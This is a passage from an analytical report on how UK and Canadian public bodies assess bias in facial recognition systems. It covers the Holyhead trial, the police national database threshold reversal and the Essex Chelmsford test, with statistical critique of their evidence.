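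A test with no false matches does not prove that the true rate is zero, so that conclusion is too strong. If *n* people are tested and none gets a false match, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. For an ethnic group, it could be as high as about 3% if 100 people were tested, or 0.3% if 1,000 were. Immigration Enforcement reported a rate of 0.0 for every group without giving the number of people tested in each.

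A longer watchlist also creates more opportunities for a false match. According to The Detail's *Dublin-Holyhead facial recognition trial scans thousands but finds no matches*, the Holyhead watchlist grew from 1,942 people to 6,535 between November and February. If the new pictures were similar to the old ones, a passenger's chance of a false match more than tripled at the same threshold. The updated assessment doesn't mention the increase.

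Public bodies often reuse each other's evidence. Middleton (2025), the inspector who completed Greater Manchester Police's assessment, listed the same laboratory study first. Kent Police's *Equality impact assessment* (Ashby, Housego and colleagues, 2026) has the same first three entries in its version log as Essex Police's (Ashby, Housego and Jennings, 2026), so Kent probably adapted Essex's text. Sharing saves work, and a small force could hardly commission its own laboratory study. But five assessments that cite one study provide no stronger evidence than the study itself, and an error in it would affect all five.

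### Analysis by characteristic

Immigration Enforcement's analysis treats some groups in more detail than others. For sexual orientation, and for marriage and civil partnership, it wrote only that it had identified no particular disadvantage, so a reader cannot tell whether it looked for one. For disability, gender reassignment and religious head coverings, it reasoned that the software might fail to recognise some people and that they might see this as an advantage. It gave no figures for any of these groups.

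The section on age confuses missed matches with false matches. The laboratory had found that the software recognised 83% of people under 20 who were on a watchlist and 93% of those over 42. Immigration Enforcement treated this as a possible disadvantage for older people, because officers would be more likely to stop them. But these are detection rates, and an innocent passenger's risk of being stopped depends on the false positive rate for their age group. The laboratory also measured the detection rates at a threshold of 0.60, while Immigration Enforcement planned to use 0.64.

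The assessment noted that most people on the watchlist would be men. It did not give the watchlist's ethnic make-up, which also affects which groups get false matches.

Immigration Enforcement dealt with the duty's second aim, advancing equality of opportunity, in one sentence, saying that the deployments would not substantively affect it.

### Mitigations

Apart from the threshold, the main safeguard was that an officer would review each alert before approaching anyone. Immigration Enforcement did not say how often officers reject wrong alerts, or whether they do so equally well for different groups.

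Suppose the software produces ten false alerts for each of two equally sized groups, and officers dismiss eight in the first group but only four in the second. They will wrongly stop two people from the first group and six from the second, and the whole difference will come from the human check.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, says in a checklist on human intervention that the effectiveness of human oversight depends heavily on how it is designed and carried out (EDPS, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper notes that the checklist covers logs, performance indicators and staff authority to override the system. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* describes advisers who had the power to override a system's classifications but often couldn't use it because of heavy workloads, poor training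 and pressure from their organisation.

Immigration Enforcement counts wrong alerts and wrong interventions separately, so it could eventually measure how many mistakes its officers prevent. Its *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) gives zero for both, so officers had no false alerts to catch. Right to Remain says officers responding to an alert in Manchester stopped the wrong person, then somebody else in a similar black puffer jacket. A higher threshold would not prevent that kind of mistake.

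Practice can also differ from the plan. Immigration Enforcement had promised signs to warn people that they were approaching the recognition zone. Right to Remain, which opposes the technology, reported that the signs in Manchester stood right beside the vans and estimated that the zone extended at least 50 metres. The group could not confirm the distance, but the position of a sign is easy to check.

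### Sign-off and review

The deputy director who signed the assessment declared that the evidence showed compliance with the equality duty. *Live Facial Recognition Policy Document* (Wilkinson, Parker and Granger, 2026) lists the same official as the "SRO", which in government normally means the senior responsible owner of a project. This makes clear who is accountable, but it also means the person judging the evidence had a stake in the project going ahead. A Home Office lawyer cleared the October version, but the form has no place for an independent statistician to do the same.

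Immigration Enforcement signed the updated assessment on 18 February 2026, ahead of the 2 March review date it had set. The Home Office published the update on 24 February, in the same week as a second Holyhead trial announced by Immigration Enforcement (2025). The update includes none of the results of the November trial, which had been public for six weeks by then. In that trial, the system scanned 7,512 faces and produced two alerts, both correct, and officers made one arrest.

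Those results would have been reassuring about the overall rate of false alerts, but not about the rate for small groups. With no false alerts among 7,512 faces, the true rate was probably below 0.04%. If an ethnic group made up 2% of the passengers, or about 150 faces, its own rate could still have been as high as 2%. Nobody can calculate the real figure because, as in South Wales, the system immediately deletes unmatched faces. Immigration Enforcement planned to record, but not publish, the protected characteristics of people its officers intercepted, which would have covered two people in November.

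The February update also removed a safeguard in the October version, under which passengers could avoid the cameras without this being grounds for further examination. The only description of the change in the update's log is "Updated". Right to Remain says police in Manchester described a young Black man as suspicious after he walked past with his hood up and his face down on a cold day. One incident cannot establish a pattern, but the deleted safeguard might have discouraged this kind of stop.

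The next review was due on 1 August 2026. Some forces revise their documents often. British Transport Police issued new versions in June and July 2026, the second after talks with Transport for London. A version log can show that the text changed, but not that anyone checked the system again.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal government leaves less to the author. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets rules for systems that make or support administrative decisions about people. Departments must complete a questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before they put the system to work, and publish the final results. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk:

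| Area | Examples of what the questions cover | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Project | Reasons for automation; effects on disabled people | 10 | 22 |
| System | What it can do; who developed it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs; use of protected characteristics | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Rights, health and income; whether a decision is reversible; performance for different people | 20 | 52 |
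| Data | Personal information; measures to reduce bias | 16 | 55 |
| Total (raw impact score) | | 65 | 169 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, such as consultation, data quality, audit trails and appeals. A department can deduct 15% from its raw impact score only if it earns at least 80% of these points, which takes 62. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level.

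The level then decides how much scrutiny the system gets. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) sets out some of the differences:

| Impact level | Score | Outside experts for peer review | Contingency plan |
|---|---:|---|---|
| I (little to none) | 0–25% | None | No |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | At least one | No |
| III (high) | 51–75% | At least one | Yes |
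| IV (very high) | 76–100% | At least two | Yes |

Human involvement in decisions also increases with the level. Every system, even at Level I, needs testing, monitoring of its outcomes and a way for people to challenge its decisions.

A system with a raw score of 90, which is 53% of the maximum, is at Level III if it has 61 mitigation points. One more point lowers its score to 76.5, or 45%, and moves it to Level II. The department then no longer needs a contingency plan, though the system may be almost identical.

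Missing information is a more serious problem. Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because departments get no credit for safeguards they cannot confirm, but for risk questions it makes the system look safer. A raw score of 45 (27%, Level II) would fall to 40 (24%, Level I) if the department did not know answers worth five points. The system would then not need peer review, in which an expert might have noticed the gaps. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal instead treated a lack of information as a reason to make enquiries.

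The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give a raw score of 30 and a low impact level, Level I, to a system that helps officials manage a workload of claims. The score comes from an older version of the questionnaire. Because of its level, the system needed no peer review, no notice to the people affected and no Gender-based Analysis Plus, Canada's method for examining how a policy affects different groups.

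From Level II upwards, reviewers check the department's answers against its documents, including evidence of bias testing, but do not have to repeat the tests. The department chooses the reviewers and may pay them, although it must deal with any conflict of interest. It must publish the review, or a plain summary, before the system goes into use.

The score measures how much could go wrong, not whether the system discriminates. Two systems could get the same score even if one made errors equally often across groups and the other made them three times as often about Indigenous people as about others. The World Privacy Forum (2024) also points out that the tool relies on self-assessment.

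Canada has revised its rules over time. An earlier review by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat found that departments did not have to publish anything about peer reviews and had no deadline for releasing their assessments. People the Secretariat consulted wanted better assessments that were easier to find, a public register of systems, and a check on whether the existing requirements worked.

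The British and Canadian examples show how assessments can go wrong, but not how often they contain test results by group or how often public bodies update them after launch. To find out whether assessments predict discrimination, researchers would have to compare a large number of them with what later happened to people. The Holyhead assessment would be of little use for this because Immigration Enforcement has published no results by group.

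### The case for writing one

Assessments still have advantages, most obviously their timing. After the *Bridges* judgment, government advisers argued in the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Public Sector Equality Duty and bias in algorithms* (2020) that public bodies should consider bias during development and deployment or risk breaching the duty. A council that asks how errors vary by ethnicity before signing a contract can still choose another supplier.

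An assessment can also uncover problems that a bias test would miss. Immigration Enforcement considered, without needing an error rate, whether its cameras could capture wheelchair users, whether flashing lights might affect people with epilepsy and how partially sighted passengers would learn about the scanning. It planned to station an officer at the start of the zone to answer questions.

A published assessment also gives outsiders something to check. Immigration Enforcement committed to a threshold of 0.64, and its figures for November show that it used that setting throughout. Anyone comparing the two versions can see that the right to avoid the cameras has gone. Without the documents, a passenger would be unlikely to discover either fact.

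An assessment may stop a bad project before it affects anyone. This benefit is hard to measure because a body that abandons a plan early may never publish the assessment. Published assessments therefore come mostly from projects that went ahead, and probably make the process look less useful than it is.

How much an assessment can reveal depends on the type of harm:

| Harm | Assessment before launch | Laboratory test | Data from use |
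|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people cannot read the signs or use the service | Yes, if the authors consult them | Rarely | Yes, through complaints and observation |
| The software makes more false matches for one group | Only if it includes a suitable test | Yes, for the version and settings tested | Yes, if the body knows how many people from each group it scanned |
| A watchlist contains many more people from one group | Yes, if the authors examine the list | Only if the test uses the real list | Yes |
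| Police use the system mostly in certain neighbourhoods | Yes, if they have already chosen the locations | No | Yes |
| Staff check alerts less carefully for one group | It can identify the risk but not measure it | Only if staff take part | Yes, if the body records what they do with each alert |
| Errors increase after an update or a move to a new place | No, unless someone revises it using new evidence | Only if someone repeats the test | Yes, if monitoring continues |
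| People stay away because they fear being scanned | Possibly, through consultation | No | Only with surveys, because these people are missing from the system's records |

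## How a biased face-search system stayed in use on the police national database

British police can search a national collection of custody photographs for the face of an unknown suspect. This is called retrospective facial recognition because the suspect's picture comes from an earlier event, such as a burglary recorded on CCTV. The search runs on the Police National Database, which the Home Office provides with the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), the body that coordinates police forces. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the search software made more mistakes about women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. Forces were still using the software in December 2025, when the Home Office published a test of it.

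### How a search works

According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test, the database holds about 19 million custody images and forces run around 25,000 face searches a month. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, gives a lower figure of over 16.5 million facial records.

A trained operator starts a search by uploading a picture of the unknown person, known as the probe image. The software, made by Cognitec, compares it with the stored faces, gives each one a similarity score, and returns a list of the most similar faces, known as candidates. The operator compares the candidates with the probe image by eye and passes any apparent match to an investigating officer, who should look for other evidence before acting on it.

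Two settings control the list: the maximum number of candidates and the threshold, which is the score a face needs to be included. Without a threshold, the software returns the most similar faces it has even when the suspect is not in the database, in which case all of them are wrong.

Testers therefore need two measures of accuracy:

- The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are in the database that return the right person. It is the equivalent of the detection rate for a fraud model.
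- The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return a candidate above the threshold.

A higher threshold reduces both rates. A laboratory can calculate them because it decides whose pictures go in the database. Police forces don't know in advance whether the suspect is in the database, so they can't calculate either rate from their search records alone.

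### What the laboratory found

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (October 2025) describes a test of the Cognitec software version that the police use. The laboratory had pictures of 401 people, of whom 168 were white, 111 Black and 98 Asian. The adults came from acting and extras agencies, and those under 18 came from the Police Cadets. Some pictures were in the style of custody photographs, while others were selfies or snapshots taken indoors and outdoors.

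To build a database, the laboratory added about 180,000 filler images, which were real custody images from the Metropolitan Police. They included roughly 30,000 images of women and 30,000 of men from each of the Asian, Black and white groups. The laboratory then ran 3,513 searches for people who had another picture in the database and 3,914 for people who did not.

With no threshold, the right person came top in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The group even included a pair of identical twins, and the software never mistook one for the other. Differences between groups appeared once the laboratory applied a threshold:

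| Threshold | True positive rate, everyone | False positive rate, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

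At a threshold of 0.8, about 4 in every 10,000 searches for white people who are not in the database would return at least one false candidate. The figure would be about 400 for Asian people, 550 for Black people and 990 for Black women. A single search can return several false candidates, so the number of people wrongly listed could be higher.

The rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so a test that reported results by race and by sex separately would have hidden the worst result. The rate also differed by age, at 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 or over.

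The ratio of false positive rates between groups depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.8, the rate was 0.1% for white women and about 100 times that for Black women. At 0.7, the ratio was only about five because the rate for white women had risen to 14.9%. But the lower threshold was worse for both groups, and the gap between them grew from about 980 false results per 10,000 searches to about 5,670.

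Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed the false positives but made detection unequal. The software then found 98% of the Asian people who were in the database, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people. This difference could also matter to victims, if the police are less likely to identify their attacker.

### How reliable the figures are

The laboratory's rate of 0.04% is surprisingly small for a test of this size. White people made up 168 of the 401 subjects, so they probably accounted for about 1,640 of the 3,914 searches. A single mistake in 1,640 searches would already give a rate of 0.06%.

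The laboratory probably calculated a rate for each person and then averaged the rates. Suppose one white woman appeared in 15 searches and one of them returned a false candidate. Her rate would be 6.7%, and everyone else's would be zero. The average across 168 people would be 0.04%. The standard error, a measure of how much a result might vary by chance, was also 0.04%, which fits this explanation because the average and the standard error are almost equal when every value except one is zero.

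So the rate for white people is probably based on one mistaken search. If the searches are independent, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%. The rate for Black people would then be about 18 times as high, instead of the 137 times the published figures imply. It is much more certain that there is a gap than how large it is. According to the laboratory, chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in 1,000 tests.

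The figure for Black women comes from only 60 people, and a reasonable range for it is about 5% to 15%.

Police searches are also harder than the ones in the test. The laboratory's photographs were generally sharp and showed the whole face, while a CCTV frame may be blurred or taken from above. The laboratory warned that image quality can shift the scores, so the police may need different thresholds for different pictures. The police database is about 100 times larger than the test one, which gives each search more chances to find a lookalike. The false positive rates in real use are therefore unknown and could well be higher than in the test.

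### Who is harmed by a false match

A false match in a retrospective search directly affects somebody whose photograph is already in the database, and who may now become a suspect, rather than the person in the CCTV picture. With live facial recognition, the person affected is the one walking past the camera.

People on the list usually belong to the same group as the person the police are looking for, though not always. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who would come top of the list if the mix of people in the probe images matched police arrest figures, and none of them were in the database:

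| Group | Share of arrests | Share of false top candidates at a threshold of 0.7 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 29% |

Asian and Black people together made up about 17% of arrests but 56% of the false top candidates. Part of the difference comes from the test database, which contained equal numbers from each group and so had more Asian and Black lookalikes than a typical set of arrest photographs. The laboratory also noted that the choice of probe images can affect the results more than the software's bias does. If police search for more Black suspects, more Black people will appear on the candidate lists, even if the software is unbiased.

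Many people in the database have no conviction. In *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*, Wilding and Milmo report that the police never charged large numbers of them. Computer Weekly cites an official review that found hundreds of thousands of unlawfully retained custody images, and a former biometrics commissioner's estimate of "probably several million".

Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* describes how police arrested a man named Choudhury for a burglary 100 miles away, although he offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton that day. They had his photograph only because of a wrongful arrest in 2021, after somebody attacked him on a night out. The second arrest produced another photograph, which he fears will lead to more mistakes. He has complained to Thames Valley Police.

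### From the launch to the first warnings

The Home Office says it added face searches to the database in 2013, but other accounts give 2014 as the year forces could first use them. The biometrics commissioner at the time, Alastair MacGregor, had asked the police to keep him informed. According to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*, he learned at a meeting of police chiefs that the search had gone live five days earlier, with 12 million custody images already loaded. MacGregor's legal remit covered only DNA and fingerprints, so he could do little more than write a letter of concern.

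His successor, Paul Wiles, warned in 2017 that the uneven quality of custody photographs could lead to "false intelligence or wrongful allegations". The warning was about errors in general and included no measurements by race or sex.

The Home Office upgraded the algorithm in 2021. By then the Court of Appeal had ruled in the *Bridges* case that a police force must make reasonable enquiries about bias before or during the use of such software. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Home Office tested the new version in 2022. It returned seven times as many correct matches as the old one, but produced more false positives for women than for men, and its performance varied between racial groups.

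So the Home Office had evidence of a possible problem two years before police chiefs received the warning that led them to change the threshold. It commissioned the independent test in winter 2023, alongside work to significantly increase the number of face searches.

### The higher threshold and its reversal

After police chiefs heard about the laboratory's findings in September 2024, the NPCC ordered a higher threshold. According to NPCC documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, this significantly reduced the effect of the bias by race, age and sex. It also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that a "once effective tactic" now gave them few useful results, and the NPCC reversed the change the following month.

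At 25,000 searches a month, the fall would mean about 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match, so the investigators' objection is understandable. But possible matches can be wrong, and the value of the lost results depends on how many were correct.

Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about seven in every 100 true matches in the laboratory test, but three quarters of the results disappeared in practice. The test doesn't show how many of those lost results were true matches. Some may have been true matches that scored low because the pictures were poor. Others may have been false candidates, which the higher threshold was meant to remove. The police could have checked a sample of the lost results to see how many had led to a confirmed identification. If few had, the higher threshold was mostly saving officers' time.

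Many results may be false. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found that Police Scotland, which ran 3,813 searches on the database in 2023–24, identified a potential match in only about 2% of its searches. That figure may count only the matches left after a human check, in which case operators were rejecting most of what the software returned. But forces may count matches differently or search with different kinds of pictures, so comparing them gives only weak evidence.

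The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold the police were using after the reversal. But the Home Office disclosed that at the police's operational setting, the software found the right person in over 99% of searches for people in the database. The laboratory measured 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.8, so the setting was probably about 0.8 or lower. The differences between groups were already large at 0.8. The Home Office nevertheless said the software was more likely to list some groups wrongly only in "a limited set of circumstances".

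The police kept using the lower threshold for more than a year before the public learned of the test, and probably ran around 300,000 searches in that time. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that in spring 2025 the police inspectorate encouraged forces to make fuller use of these searches. Essex Police, by contrast, paused its live facial recognition cameras, which use a different product, after a study found racial bias, Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*.

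### Publication and the missing equality assessments

The Home Office published the test on 4 December 2025. The next day, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, said it had learned of the bias only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called this disappointing because her office had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, responded that meaningful oversight requires the timely publication of research.

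The equality duty applied to the police throughout this period, but there is very little public information about how they met it. The Home Office says that after the test the NPCC "updated impact and equitability assessments" in line with the duty, which implies that earlier versions existed. The Home Office doesn't say when the police wrote those versions or what they contained, so it is unclear whether any assessment covered the launch, the new algorithm in 2021 or the decision to lower the threshold in 2024.

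Each of those decisions called for different evidence. At the launch, the police could at least have asked the supplier for error rates by group. In 2021 they had the *Bridges* judgment and a new product to test. After the 2022 tests, an assessment that still described the risk of bias as theoretical would have been wrong. By autumn 2024 they had an independent measurement and knew the effect of raising the threshold, which was far more evidence than South Wales Police had when it lost in court.

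It is harder to say whether the reversal complied with the duty, because the duty left the final choice to police chiefs, who knew about the bias and knew that a higher threshold would reduce it.

However, they appear to have judged the drawback of the higher threshold mainly by how many results they lost, when they needed to know how many of those results were correct. Each force also had to consider the matter itself rather than leave it to the NPCC.

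Under the ban on discrimination, a force would also have to justify any indirect discrimination by showing that the lower threshold was proportionate, and a court would probably ask about settings in between. In laboratory tests, a threshold of 0.85 kept 97.4% of true matches and cut the false positive rate for Black women from 9.9% to 1.2%. The same setting might work less well on CCTV pictures, but a force would need evidence of that. Pete Fussey, a professor who has independently reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights" and was unlikely to survive legal scrutiny.

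### Whether human checks protect people

The police say the bias in the software does not carry over into investigations, because people make the decisions. A trained operator and an investigating officer both look at every potential match. The police treat a match as intelligence, meaning a lead that cannot serve as evidence. The Home Office says these safeguards have always been in place. After the test, the police reissued their training and guidance to remind staff of them.

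Human checks of the software's candidates must stop many mistakes, or police forces would be pursuing a suspect after more than half of their searches. But the National Physical Laboratory tested only the software, so its study can't show how many false candidates people reject or whether they do so equally well for every group.

If officers checked results equally well for every group, there would be fewer false matches, but the ratio between groups would not change. For example, if they rejected 90% of false matches for everyone, the number per 10,000 searches at a threshold of 0.8 would fall from 990 to 99 for Black women and from 10 to 1 for white women. Black women would still face 99 times as many false matches. To remove the difference, officers would have to be much better at spotting false matches of Black women than of white women.

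According to the NPCC documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database as of November 2025. This offers limited reassurance, because forces had not been tracking what happened after each search. Computer Weekly reports that Police Scotland held no data on false positives or on the outcomes of its searches. It is also not known how many people the police have questioned because of a false match.

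The Home Office asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces in England and Wales, to examine these searches. The inspectorate published its report on 11 November 2026. Inspectors found that some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence", according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), an article based on Guardian coverage. Some investigators did not make enough further enquiries before acting on a match, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action.

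Those findings contradict the claim that officers always look for supporting evidence. The inspectors also found that some users uploaded blurred pictures or pictures containing several faces, which made reliable matches less likely. Words such as "some" and "a small number" don't show how common these problems are, though, and most searches may follow the rules.

*Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, reports some of the inspectorate's figures. UK police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. If the inspectors counted matches the same way as the NPCC, that share was well above the 56% that forces had before they briefly raised the threshold. Reviewers would then have had more false candidates to catch, unless the software or the pictures had improved.

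According to CaraComp, the police also failed to log some searches. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch said this meant people could wrongly become suspects without realising why. They would have little chance of bringing a complaint or a discrimination claim, and the police would have no record from which to measure errors by group.

The inspectorate found that the police were still keeping custody images they should have deleted, and that there was no comprehensive law on facial recognition. The government had promised one a week earlier in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the NPCC, said the police remained committed to using the technology ethically and proportionately, and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of its "exciting possibilities".

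### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office's long-term answer is to replace the Cognitec software with an algorithm from another supplier, IDEMIA. It chose the algorithm through an open competition, partly based on how well the bidders' algorithms performed in its own test environment. The IDEMIA algorithm will run within a new national facial matching service. The National Physical Laboratory has tested the algorithm for retrospective searches and for operator-initiated facial recognition, in which an officer photographs someone and searches for a match.

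The Home Office says the police can use the new algorithm at settings with "no significant demographic variation in performance". That is encouraging, but the old algorithm, Cognitec, nearly met the same description. It produced no false positives at a threshold of 0.9, and at 0.85 the laboratory found no statistically significant differences in false positives between groups. The rate at 0.85 was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women, but the test included only 60 Black women, too few for that difference to count as significant.

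The IDEMIA algorithm will be an improvement only if it finds more of the right people at a threshold that is fair to every group, including when the picture is poor. Otherwise, forces may again complain about losing leads and ask for a lower threshold. The police could guard against this by publishing the threshold they use and the error rates for each group at that threshold, and by explaining any later change.

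In December 2025 the Home Office planned to begin operational testing of the new algorithm early in 2026 and expected it to enter service that year. The inspectors' report in November 2026 still described an algorithm that was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, so the replacement was probably not yet in use at the time of the inspection, more than two years after police chiefs learned of the bias.

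## How a street test in Essex contradicted the evidence used at launch

Before Essex Police began using live facial recognition regularly in August 2024, four years after the *Bridges* judgment, it asked its supplier for evidence about bias. The supplier cited American tests in which the software had recognised almost everybody and had shown little difference between racial groups. Six months after the launch, researchers sent actors past the force's cameras in Chelmsford. The system missed about half of the people it should have found, and it found Black people more often than white people.

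### The evidence at launch

The force bought its system from Digital Barriers, which supplies software made by the Israeli company Corsight. In the February 2026 version of the force's equality assessment, Ashby, Housego and Jennings describe two American tests from 2022 that the supplier had passed on to the force.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, tested how often the software wrongly matched photographs of two different people. It made 10 such errors per 10,000 comparisons for white men, 7 for Black men, 5 for white women and 11 for Black women. The supplier described the difference between the highest and lowest rates, 6 in 10,000, as the smallest of any algorithm tested.

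The US Department of Homeland Security tested how often the software recognised people in busy conditions. It recognised 99.8% of them overall and more than 99.3% in every skin tone group.

The force also spent two days in July 2024 testing the system on police officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities. It recorded no false alerts at a threshold of 45 on a scale of 1 to 100, and chose a stricter threshold of 55 for its deployments.

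### What critics said in 2025

Big Brother Watch obtained an earlier version of the assessment under freedom of information law. According to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment*, the force had promised to use a threshold of 60 or above because false positives were equally common across groups at that level. But this figure came from a test of NEC's software, which Essex does not use. Each product scores faces differently, so a score of 60 can mean different things in different products. Despite its promise, the force has used a threshold of 55 for every deployment.

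Karen Yeung, a professor at Birmingham Law School, called the assessment "clearly inadequate" and said the force had relied only on tests of other forces' algorithms. Her claim about the tests went too far, because both American tests involved Corsight software, though they had other weaknesses.

Subtracting the rates makes the gap look small, but the rate for Black women was more than twice the rate for white women. Computer Weekly also looked at NIST's comparison of a wider range of groups by age, sex and region. The highest rate was 113 times the lowest, and at least 21 other algorithms had a smaller ratio.

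NIST's figures also came from comparing one photograph with one other, as a passport gate does, rather than with a whole watchlist. If each comparison had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false match, a passer-by compared with 2,000 people would have about an 86% chance of at least one false match. The police must therefore use a much stricter setting than the one used for NIST's figures, and the gap between groups may be different at that setting.

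The Homeland Security test covered missed matches but not differences in false matches. Corsight called Computer Weekly's account "partial, manipulated and misleading" but did not say which facts it disputed.

As of 16 January 2025, after months of deployments, the force had not carried out or commissioned any "formal or detailed" testing. It told Computer Weekly that its contract required the supplier to ensure sufficient testing. Such a clause is useful, but the Court of Appeal had already held that a force cannot delegate the equality duty to its supplier.

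### The test in Chelmsford

Essex Police commissioned the University of Cambridge to test the live facial recognition system. In February 2025, 188 paid actors walked past working cameras on police vans. The researchers knew who was on the watchlist, so they could count the people the system missed. Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey published the results on 12 March 2026 in *Live Facial Recognition: Accuracy, Watchlists, and Deterrence*.

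At the force's threshold, the system correctly identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. It identified men more often than women. Among people on the list who passed the cameras, the share it identified was about ten percentage points higher for Black people than for white people.

Wilding and Booth report that about a quarter of the 188 participants were Black, or roughly 47 people. If all 188 were on the watchlist and walked past once, and the ten-point gap was between Black participants and everyone else, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −6.5 to 26.5 points, so chance alone could explain the gap.

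The evidence that a gap existed is better than the evidence about its size. Bland and Verrey found a statistically significant difference, so they presumably counted several walks per person. If they used the usual 5% level, the 95% confidence interval around the ten-point gap would lie between 0 and 20 points. Even that range could be too narrow if the analysis treated every walk as independent, because ten walks by one person provide less information than one walk each by ten people.

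False alerts were rare, but four of the six people whom the system misidentified were Black. If every participant had been equally likely to be misidentified, the chance of four or more of the six being Black would have been about 4%. The researchers thought chance alone was an unlikely explanation, yet the force wrote in its assessment that there was no disparity in incorrect identifications. Both statements could be right if some of the mistakes occurred only at thresholds below 55. Six people are too few to measure a difference reliably.

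### Why the laboratory reached a different verdict

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes a second test, which national police bodies commissioned. The laboratory replayed videos of 401 people through the Corsight software. Each person had walked past police cameras about ten times in the summer of 2022, when the laboratory was testing NEC's product.

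| | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 188 | 401 |
| Place and date of filming | Chelmsford, February 2025 | London and Cardiff, July and August 2022 |
| Method | The force's system, running live | Recorded video |
| Detection rate at a threshold of 55 | 50.7% | 89.3% |
| Gap between Black and white people | About 10 points | 3.2 points |
| Statistically significant? | Yes | No |

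The laboratory's software identified 90.8% of Black people and 87.6% of white people. The laboratory's published standard errors give a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to 7 points for the gap. This overlaps with the likely range for the Cambridge study, so the two results are closer than the verdicts suggest.

The gap was larger among men: the rate was 94.3% for Black men and 86.5% for white men. Taken alone, that difference has an interval of about 3 to 13 points, which excludes zero. But these were the highest and lowest rates of the six groups, and comparing only the extremes exaggerates the evidence. Allowing for all 15 pairs of groups widens the interval to about 0 to 15 points. When the laboratory compared all six groups together, it found that chance could plausibly explain the differences.

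The laboratory's test conditions were probably easier. The weather was bright, and the watchlist included clear, custody-style photographs of the participants taken the day they walked. Even so, the detection rate ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on one day in Piccadilly Circus. That day in Piccadilly Circus also had the most Black participants, so part of the laboratory's racial gap may have been due to the location.

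The low detection rate in Chelmsford could also have made the gap bigger. Slightly lower scores for one group cause few extra misses when most people score far above the threshold, but many more when only about half score above it. In the laboratory, the odds of being identified were 1.4 times as high for Black people as for white people. With an overall detection rate of 50%, that ratio would produce a gap of about eight percentage points, not far from what the Cambridge researchers found.

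The software version may also explain the different results. The laboratory tested Apollo 4, and its figures may not apply to whatever version the force was running in February 2025.

The laboratory considered the software equitable at a threshold of 55, but it had only seven false alerts to compare, even with a watchlist of 180,000 faces. Those alerts were for a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man, and the published rates imply that five were for the woman. At a threshold of 50, there were 21 false alerts, and the difference between groups became statistically significant. The false positive identification rate was 2.7% for Black women and zero for white people.

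### Why the force stopped using the cameras

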